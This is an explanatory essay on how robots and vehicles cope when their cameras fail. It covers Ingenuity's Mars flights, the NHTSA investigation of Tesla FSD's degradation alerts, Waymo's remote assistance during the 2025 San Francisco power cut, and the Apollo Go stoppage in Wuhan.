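Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter, flew 72 times on Mars between 2021 and 2024. It could not hover for long or ask anyone for help during a flight. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025) gives the signal delay between Earth and Mars as at least 5 minutes. A question and its answer would therefore take at least 10 minutes, while flight 53, for example, was planned to last 136 seconds.

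The helicopter estimated its motion mainly from an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. Software added up these measurements to get speed and position, so small errors added up too. If the sensor overstated sideways acceleration by 0.05 m/s² (a figure invented for illustration), the estimated speed would be off by 5 cm/s and the position by 2.5 cm after one second. After 30 seconds, the errors would be 1.5 m/s and 22.5 m.

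The software corrected these errors using a downward-pointing camera that took 30 pictures a second for most of the flight. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that the software read each picture's timestamp, predicted where known rocks and ripples should appear at that time, and compared the prediction with the picture. It then used the difference to correct its estimates of position, speed and tilt.

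On Ingenuity's flight 6, on 22 May 2021, a glitch about 54 seconds after take-off lost one image and gave every later image the wrong timestamp. (A later account from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the helicopter, refers to several lost images.) The images were sharp and current, but the software compared each one with a prediction for the wrong moment. NASA does not give the size of the timing error. If it was one frame, or 33 ms, a helicopter flying at 4 m/s would have been 13 cm from its predicted position. The software corrected for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter rocked back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees and drawing bursts of extra power.

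The helicopter still landed safely, about 5 metres from its target. Håvard Grip, the chief pilot, gives two main reasons. His team had designed the control system to stay stable despite large errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed it to ignore the camera during the last part of every descent. Once it began ignoring the camera on flight 6, the rocking stopped, and the helicopter levelled out and touched down at its normal speed.

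NASA's *What We’re Learning About Ingenuity’s Flight Control and Aerodynamic Performance* gives the team's original reasons for landing the last metre without the camera, which did not include protection against camera faults. Dust might hide the ground below that height, and the inertial sensor alone gives a smoother estimate of vertical speed. The software detects touchdown from a sudden drop in speed of at least 25 cm/s, so a jump in the estimate might make it cut the lift too early. At a descent rate of 1 m/s, the helicopter needs only about a second without the camera, too short for much error to build up. In the example above, it would gain 5 cm/s of sideways speed.

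Other robots should also have a last step into the safe state that takes little time and needs as few sensors as possible, and they should perform it on every normal run. Ingenuity had landed without using its camera five times before a fault made this necessary.

Ingenuity also carried a program called LAND_NOW, which landed the helicopter as soon as possible after any of a few dozen kinds of trouble. After flight 6, the team changed the software to tolerate lost images up to a fixed limit, and the fix worked for 46 flights. JPL's *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023) reports that on flight 53, in July 2023, the camera dropped more images than the new software allowed, and LAND_NOW ended the flight early, after 74 seconds.

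### When the safe state itself needs sight

On Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, Ingenuity climbed straight up to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the most likely explanation but notes that the data allow others. The helicopter was above smooth sand ripples, but its software needed ground with pebbles and other texture. Without good corrections, it hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways too fast, then pitched and rolled. The sudden turn overloaded the blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. Grip told SpaceNews that steep local slopes may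 have contributed.

The camera had not failed. Its images were bright, and nothing in JPL's findings suggests that any were late or missing, so checks on brightness, frame count and timestamps would probably all have passed. The relevant measure is how many features the software can track.

Ignoring the camera near the ground had worked on flight 6, but it could not correct an estimate that was already wrong. On flight 72, up to 12 seconds passed between the loss of features and the landing. In the invented example, that would add 0.6 m/s of sideways speed. The laser rangefinder could not detect sideways movement because it measured height. LAND_NOW would hardly have helped either, because the helicopter was already descending.

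To reach a safe state, Ingenuity had to know its sideways speed, and over that terrain only its camera could measure it accurately enough. A bolted-down robot arm doesn't have this problem, but a drone over water or fresh snow might. Operators have to guard against it before the flight, either by choosing a route over ground with visible texture or by adding a sensor that can measure speed without it.

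### If nobody answers

Once the machine is in a safe state, time matters less, and the remaining task is to make sure somebody comes. A good escalation has a deadline at every step. Here is a possible version for the kitchen arm, with example times that should be adjusted for what the robot holds and who is nearby.

| Time since the stop | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 min | Hold still, flash a light on the base, and send a request to the first contact |
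| 2 min | Without an acknowledgement, call a second contact and sound a spoken warning: "Hot coffee, please don't touch the arm" |
| 10 min | Without an acknowledgement from either, call a staffed service desk |
| Every 30 min after that | Repeat the calls, with the state of the load and the power supply |

A person has to acknowledge the alert, because a phone can automatically confirm that a message has arrived while its owner is asleep. A tap on "OK" shouldn't end the escalation either. A reply such as "I'll be there in five minutes" should set a new deadline, and the calls should resume if nobody has reached the arm by then. The rule for cars is stricter. A transition demand ends only when the driver has taken control or the car has started its minimum risk manoeuvre, so the driver can't dismiss it.

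Suppose each contact answers 80% of requests in time. With one contact, 20% of requests would go unanswered. With two, 4% would, and with three, 0.8%, if the contacts' failures to answer are independent. Often they are not, because two colleagues may be in the same meeting, or a power cut that darkens the kitchen may also turn off the wireless router, so no messages get out.

The robot needs a warning light and a sounder with their own battery. The people it calls for help also need to find out if it stops reporting. The robot can send a short status message every minute, and a server elsewhere can alert them after three fail to arrive. This works even if the robot has lost all power.

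While the link is down, the robot should stay in its safe state and save its message for later. It should not treat silence as permission to move. A remotely controlled robot must also stop by itself when the connection fails, because the command to stop would have to travel over the same connection. The wait can be long. After flight 52, Ingenuity was out of contact for 63 days with Perseverance, the rover that relayed its messages, according to JPL's *Ingenuity Before Flight 52's Landing* (2023). It was on the ground during that time, and it later flew again.

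Waiting sometimes reduces the danger. A mug of coffee usually cools enough within an hour or so that it can't scald anyone. If a robot arm holding the mug has received no reply after an hour, it still has no good reason to try to set the mug down without its cameras.

### Who may restart the robot, and after which checks

Camera images may come back by themselves, for example when a loose plug makes contact again. After a dropout of a few frames, it is reasonable for the arm to carry on, because it has barely paused. Carrying on automatically after a full stop is riskier, because the scene may have changed and the plug, which is still loose, could lose contact again.

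The United Nations regulation makes a similar distinction for cars. A car that has braked hard for an obstacle may drive on automatically once the danger has passed. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, however, it must not move again without manual input, and the driver can switch the system back on only after a new engine start or its equivalent. The system then has to pass its self-check again and will not switch on if a relevant fault remains. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later supplement adjusts the wording on the start cycle.

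Under the standards for industrial robots, a machine likewise must not start moving when power returns if that could hurt someone. The reset button belongs outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside, and pressing it only allows a separate start command. The same principle rules out a reset by a remote operator who sees the kitchen only through the arm's own cameras. Even if they have repaired the software, they can't tell whether someone's hand is behind the gripper, out of view.

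The person who restarts the kitchen arm should first take away the coffee. The software can then check that the frames are new, that the picture changes as a lamp blinks, and that the gripper appears in the image where the joint angles place it. It should delete any movements the policy planned before the fault. The first movement should be slow and short, with nothing in the gripper. If the fault returns within the hour, the arm should not restart again until someone has replaced the cable.

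NASA's engineers used such a test after flight 53. Flight 54, a 25-second hop straight up and down, was successful. Flight 71 later ended early, apparently because the sand below was featureless, and flight 72 was another hop to check the helicopter's systems. The helicopter could leave the sand only by flying, so the team had little choice but to test it there. This exposed it to the conditions that had probably caused the trouble, and it needed the missing information to land. An engineer testing a robot arm after a blackout can usually make a failure harmless by emptying the gripper and clearing the counter first.

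## Tesla's camera warnings and the United States defect investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, calls for help from the person already in the driver's seat. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* notes that Tesla has repeatedly said the system cannot drive itself. FSD is SAE Level 2, one level below cars whose drivers may look away until they receive a transition demand.

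FSD relies on cameras alone to detect what is on the road. A runtime monitor, the "degradation detection system", is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and warn the driver. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has been investigating whether it does so.

### From four crashes to nine

| Date | Event |
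|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts to drop radar and introduces degradation detection |
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla running FSD kills a pedestrian |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla files its report of that crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002 |
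| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 numbered requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September for eight of the answers |

The fatal crash involved a Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*. When NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation, it had reports of that crash and three others in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars.

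By March 2026, the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, with six more under review. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the monitor again failed to detect the impairment or gave too little warning. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

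The nine incidents include one death and one injury. NHTSA's table also lists two "injury incidents", which probably include the fatal crash. The Reuters report in Malay Mail lists one fatal crash and two injury crashes, so it may count the fatal crash twice.

Tesla told NHTSA that its update to the monitor "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

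There may be more than nine crashes. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can't easily check the count. Carmakers must report crashes in which a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact, but Tesla blacks out the crash narrative and software version in its reports, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*.

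The nine crashes also don't give a crash rate, which would require the distance cars had driven on FSD, preferably in poor visibility. In its letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather.

An open investigation is not a finding of defect, and the letter uses the term "alleged defect". NHTSA has to complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, but it can close the analysis without one. An engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which in this case would mean by September 2027. The latest official step on record is NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), from August. As of late 2026, no recall, closing decision or reply from Tesla appears to have become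 public.

### Why fog is harder to detect than a black frame

The brightness check that catches a black frame would pass a photograph taken in fog. The picture is bright, the bonnet and the nearest lane markings are clear, and the pixels vary plenty. What has gone is the contrast of distant objects. In uniform fog it falls roughly as

remaining contrast = *e*^(−3*d*/*V*)

where *d* is the distance to the object and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If *V* is 100 m, an object keeps 74% of its contrast at 10 m but only 22% at 50 m and 9% at 80 m. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 80 m in 2.9 seconds. The picture is therefore good where the software no longer has time to use it, and poor where it needs to look.

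Glare has a similar effect. When a car drives towards a low sun, glare may wash out only a twentieth of the picture, but that part can contain the stretch of road where the next vehicle will appear. Averages over the whole picture barely change.

An object detector's confidence scores may not reveal poor visibility, because the detector scores only the objects it finds. A car that leaves no trace in the picture gets no score. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stopped car on the next stretch of road. If the software would detect such a car 99% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1 in 100,000. If fog cuts the detection rate to 10%, finding nothing reduces it only to about 1 in 1,100, some 90 times higher than without the fog. A degradation monitor therefore has to estimate how likely the software would be to detect something if it were there.

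Software can estimate visibility from the camera images. Lane markings have a known appearance, so it can measure how quickly they fade with distance. A tracked vehicle 60 m ahead cannot disappear between two frames, so if the software loses track of it without seeing it turn off the road, the cameras are a likely cause. This clue might have been available in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle, but not in those where it never detected one. Tesla's monitoring method is not public. NHTSA asks for the monitor's logic and for how long it takes to recognise an obscurity after one comes into view.

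The agency counts only conditions that the car cannot clear. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with some bright lights. Condensation inside the camera housing is harder to deal with because wipers cannot reach it. Electrek claims that condensation forms there in Teslas and that the software sometimes fails to detect it, but gives no figures.

A more sensitive monitor would catch more of these conditions but raise more false alarms. On a road with a low sun, it might warn every driver every evening. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the counts of correct and false detections for two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks what Tesla changed from April 2023 onwards to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real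 problems.

### A yellow alert without a sound

In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports the change, and NHTSA's letter confirms it in request 14, where the agency asks for Tesla's reasons and any safety studies.

Tesla's reasons are not public. One might be that drivers had begun to ignore a red alert that sounded too often. A quiet yellow notice could also make sense for slight haze if a louder alarm followed when the cameras' view got worse. But drivers have to look at the screen to notice a silent alert, and Tesla asks them to watch the road.

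Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or none. This supports the requirement in UN Regulation No. 157 that a sound or vibration accompany a transition demand. Tesla's alert does not break the regulation, because the regulation covers a higher level of automation.

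NHTSA also asks Tesla to sort the alerts before each crash into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". The driver never receives the last kind, so it would not count as a request for help. NHTSA further asks how long before each crash the last alert came and whether a driver can swipe an alert away.

### How much warning a driver needs

The formula for a blind car's stopping distance, divided by the speed *v*, gives the seconds of warning that a driver needs before a stationary obstacle:

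*t* + *v* / (2*a*)

Here *t* is the driver's takeover time. At 100 km/h with hard braking on a dry road (*a* = 7 m/s²), the second term is 2.0 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, but some drivers take much longer. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds among 26 people asked to take over in a driving simulator when there was no emergency.

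| Takeover time | Warning needed at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| 1 s (a driver already watching the hazard) | 3.0 s |
| 2.7 s (average of the pooled studies) | 4.7 s |
| 25.7 s (slowest driver in the simulator) | 27.7 s |

With three seconds' warning, the average driver brakes for only the last 0.3 seconds and hits the obstacle at 92 km/h. With one second's warning, most drivers would not brake. NHTSA has not published how many seconds "immediately before" meant in the nine incidents.

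These figures don't transfer exactly to FSD. In many of the studies the drivers were free to do something else, whereas an FSD driver should be watching the road and can brake without any alert. People also respond faster in emergencies than in the relaxed handovers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator. But response times in such studies are measured from a clear request, and a driver may not notice a silent yellow notice for a while.

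In fog, an alert about a specific obstacle cannot come early enough. If an obstacle becomes visible 50 m ahead, a car at 100 km/h reaches it in 1.8 seconds. The average driver would have room to stop only at 49 km/h or less. So the alert has to come when visibility drops, before any obstacle appears, and the car should slow down at the same time. Slowing down also helps a driver who misses the alert. NHTSA asks Tesla whether FSD brakes, slows or steers before it hands control to the driver.

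### What the driver believes

A driver who expects the car to cope is likely to respond late. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. In the letter, the agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk promoted a video of a driver making espresso at the wheel.

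NHTSA had already raised the issue in a 2025 message to Tesla. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, objected to a planned feature that seemed to encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. She pointed out that Tesla's own manuals require an attentive driver with hands on the wheel. She also asked whether the feature was related to public statements about fewer "nags", the prompts to pay attention.

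Drivers can stop paying attention even without advertising, because a system that handles hundreds of ordinary trips leaves them little to do. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* calls this automation complacency and describes a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. A Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was running, and nothing so far links the crash to poor visibility. But if the driver's account is right, he would not have seen a yellow notice.

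If a driver doesn't respond, the car has to start stopping by itself while its cameras can still find a safe place.

### Cameras alone, or cameras and radar

Tesla argues that it removed radar because radar made the software's picture of the road worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same.

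The first claim reflects a real engineering problem. Conventional car radar measures distance and speed well but locates objects poorly in height and direction, so its readings may not distinguish a bridge over the road from a lorry stopped on the road. If radar detects an obstacle and the cameras show a clear road, the software has to choose which to act on. If it acts on radar too often, the car brakes for bridges.

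A simplified calculation shows when a second sensor helps. If two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors of standard deviation σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average of the two has the variance

1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

which is always smaller than the variance of either sensor alone. A plain average, with equal weights, has no such guarantee. The next table uses invented errors.

| Conditions | Camera error | Radar error | Plain average | Best weighting |
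|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 m | 3 m | 1.58 m | 0.95 m |
| Fog | 20 m | 3 m | 10.11 m | 2.97 m |

On a clear day, a plain average of the camera and radar estimates is worse than the camera's estimate alone, as Musk said of radar. With the best weights, radar adds almost nothing to the estimate in clear weather but supplies nearly all of it in fog. To choose those weights, the software has to detect that the camera is degraded, so a car with radar still needs a good monitor. Radar does make monitoring easier. If it detects a vehicle 60 m ahead while the cameras show only haze, the disagreement is a warning that the cameras may be degraded.

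In messages that Electrek published, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, replied that it did, and argues that high-resolution radar is now common. He also reports that Tesla's engineers tried to talk Musk out of the change to cameras alone. The comparison with human eyes only weakly supports Musk's position, because people also crash in fog and glare.

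Tesla's other answer is to get more information from the cameras. According to NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting" on an April 2025 earnings call and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Working from the sensor's raw light measurements could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards near a bright sun. It can't restore detail where the sensor has reached its maximum reading, and it would help much less in fog, which scatters the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

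Radar's long waves pass through fog and dust. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies its own light and so works better than cameras in glare and darkness, but thick fog and dust scatter its pulses too. Jalopnik, which argues for using other sensors, is therefore right that low visibility has little effect on radar but overstates when it says the same of lidar.

It isn't clear how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented. Radar detects vehicles well, so it might have helped in the crashes where FSD missed a vehicle ahead. Pedestrians reflect much less of the signal, so it's harder to judge whether radar would have helped in the fatal crash.

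Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and has sent a letter asking for the tests and messages behind it. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would detect what cameras miss. That may be right, but a title is weak evidence. The letter also asks how far away Tesla's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and those distances would be better evidence of whether radar is needed.

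## Remote help for robotaxis when many vehicles ask at once

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so when it loses a camera it has to handle the problem itself or call a person for remote help. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a car whose camera lens was covered by a tree branch caught in its wipers. The car drove itself back to its depot using its other sensors, which include lidar and radar.

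The car couldn't remove the branch, but it could drive to people who could, instead of blocking a lane while it waited for them. This is a good argument for sensors that don't all fail from the same cause. However, the account is the company's own, from a talk in which Dolgov argued against relying on cameras alone. TechRadar's retelling omits the distance, the speed and whether a remote helper took part. The branch seems to have covered only one of the car's cameras, so the story doesn't show that a Waymo car can drive with all of them dark.

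### What the helper may decide

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote helpers to seven companies, including Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, and all seven replied by letter. Waymo's helpers, called Remote Assistance agents, advise a car only when it requests help and don't watch the cars between requests. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car's software controls the steering and brakes throughout, and it can delay or reject the advice. Waymo writes that in most cases the software finds the answer before an agent replies.

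This is remote assistance, with one possible exception. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) with the steering at a fixed angle. Nobody had used this tool outside training when Waymo wrote its letter.

Waymo's letter and its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) both confirm the often-reported figures of 70 operators and delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any moment, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines, so the total staff must be larger. If each agent worked 40 hours a week, covering 70 seats day and night would take about 300 people. With a fleet of 3,000 cars, there were about 43 cars for each agent on duty. But agents may handle only the kinds of request they are certified for, so fewer than 70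 may be able to answer any particular question.

The median time for a signal to travel one way is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. These figures don't include the time an agent needs to look at the scene and decide. Waymo says only that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds".

With a one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, a car moving at 30 km/h travels 2 m before its message arrives and 4 m before even an instant reply could reach it. The delay matters less for advice than it would for steering, because the car can check advice against what its sensors detect now. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote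 assistance.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars had working cameras and were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

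The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, by Waymo (2026) and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA, 2026). SFMTA wrote its filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
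| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
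| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service except where the power is still out |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. But one of its cars was blocking a substation at 14:20, which doesn't fit that account well, although the car may have stopped for another reason. Emergency dispatchers were also calling Waymo's hotline from about 15:00.

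Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, nearly two per car on average, that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car could not proceed without outside help under California's definition. Waymo notes that the count includes ordinary delays, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a hearing on 2 March 2026, but that figure must refer to stops.

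More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA says someone had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Neither the 96% figure nor the count of crossings accounts for how long cars waited, so a car that held up an ambulance for half an hour and then drove off would count as a success in both.

The city identified 42 incidents between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA believes the true numbers are higher because city staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

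Calling Waymo didn't help much. Dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline for emergency crews and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo acknowledged at the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to people who called.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He seems mostly right, because each car did roughly what its designers intended. But the designers had chosen to let a car wait in the road for an answer, which works only if replies come quickly.

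### How the queue grows

As an illustration, suppose 500 cars ask for confirmation at the same moment, all 70 agents are free, and each request takes 30 seconds. The agents clear 140 requests a minute in rounds of 70, so the last ten cars get their answers in the eighth round, after four minutes. The average car waits about two minutes, which is a long time if it has stopped in a junction.

A long power cut is worse, because a car that gets across one dark junction soon reaches another. Each car drives, asks, waits and drives again. If the agents are always busy, the average time from request to answer is

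cars / (answers per minute) − minutes of driving between requests

The next table applies this to 800 cars, again with invented figures.

| Agents free | Time per request | Driving between requests | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 s | 5 min | 43 s |
| 70 | 60 s | 5 min | 6.4 min |
| 35 | 60 s | 5 min | 17.9 min |
| 70 | 60 s | 20 min | About 1 min |

From the first row to the second, the time needed to handle each request doubles, and the cars wait nine times as long. A service can therefore seem well staffed until the questions get slightly harder. In the last row, the cars ask less often, so the agents have spare capacity and the queue disappears.

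Waymo's main change works in the same way. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars the reason the signals are dark and reduces requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. At the March hearing, Waymo added that it had trained its hotline staff further and created a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity for such emergencies.

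The rule for when a single robot should ask for help took the reply time as given, but in a fleet, every request also lengthens the wait for the cars behind it in the queue. At 140 answers a minute, one needless request at the front of a queue of 500 adds 0.43 seconds to each of the other 499 waits, or about three and a half minutes in total.

Answering one car at a time can also cause trouble. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may have to move one car before another can follow, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

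A car waiting for help also needs a time limit. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, writes that if no helper responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses its connection similarly looks for a place to pull over. In San Francisco, however, many of the connections presumably worked and the answers came late. Waymo's filing mentions no time limit after which a car waiting at a dark signal would park. A limit of, say, 30 seconds would have cleared some junctions if the cars could find somewhere to park.

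### A cause that blinds the whole fleet

There appears to be no public report of a robotaxi fleet losing its cameras all at once, but it could happen in several ways. If 3,000 cars each lost their cameras once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the failures were independent, the agents would receive about three such calls an hour. A dust storm could cause many calls at once because it reaches every car in the same part of the city within minutes. Smoke from a large fire can do the same, and the fire would also fill the streets with emergency vehicles that need to get past.

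The car with the branch over one camera lens still had its lidar, but thick dust impairs both lidar and cameras. A car with only radar left may struggle to do more than stop.

A faulty software update could affect cars in different cities, even in clear weather. If an update sets the camera exposure far too short, every car that installs it gets nearly black pictures, and extra cameras don't help because they all run the same software. If the update also breaks the brightness check, the cars may not ask for help. Companies usually limit this risk by releasing updates in stages. If the first stage goes to 1% of a fleet of 3,000, only 30 cars are affected, and the company can stop the release before the other cars install it.

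Power cuts and disasters can also disconnect robotaxis from remote helpers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the San Francisco outage disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck at the same time.

### The helper looks through the same cameras

A request from a car whose cameras have failed is also much harder to answer than a question about a traffic light. Zoox writes that its tool shows helpers the same images and sound that the car's software receives, so they would see a black picture, as would the remote operator of a robot arm whose cameras have failed. A faster connection would not fix this.

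If one camera has failed, the helper may still have the other cameras' views, the lidar and radar data, and the car's position on the map. If every camera has failed, the helper could ask a passenger what is outside or look at the street through a nearby robotaxi's cameras. These sources might be enough to decide that the car should stay where it is, but they are a poor basis for telling it to drive.

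The companies' main safeguard also gets weaker. Zoox writes that if a helper's information is out of date, the car will not act on advice that conflicts with reality. But a car with no working sensors can't detect the conflict, such as a cyclist who makes the advice dangerous, and the helper can't check the road either.

Teleoperation needs a live view even more. Tesla allows its operators to drive a robotaxi remotely only when every other form of help has failed. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when they take control, and they may then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds. If a Tesla's cameras had failed, the operator would have little information to steer by.

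### Wrong advice

A car can also follow bad advice when its sensors work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a case that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined in early 2026. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote helper and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. According to the NTSB's title for the case, the bus was picking up pupils.

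Markey's office asks whether the helper lacked a US driving licence or received old images because of a slow connection, but neither has been shown. A school bus normally keeps its sign out for many seconds, so a quarter-second delay is unlikely to explain the mistake by itself.

The case shows a limit to the car's right to refuse advice. A car can fairly easily reject a path that runs through a parked van, because its sensors detect the van. But if it asks for help because it can't tell whether a bus has stopped for children, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The same would apply to a car with a dirty lens that asked whether the road ahead was clear.

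It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are. Markey asked each company about every crash or near miss in which remote help played a part. Waymo treated that information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. All seven companies declined to say how often their helpers intervene.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, reports that police began receiving calls at about 20:57 and that videos showed cars standing on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system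 failure', police say*.

The police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some didn't want to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

Passengers' experiences of asking for help varied widely. One pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the later restart. The car's screen had displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. Another passenger said they pressed the button several times and the system hung up each time. Reaching customer service took more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

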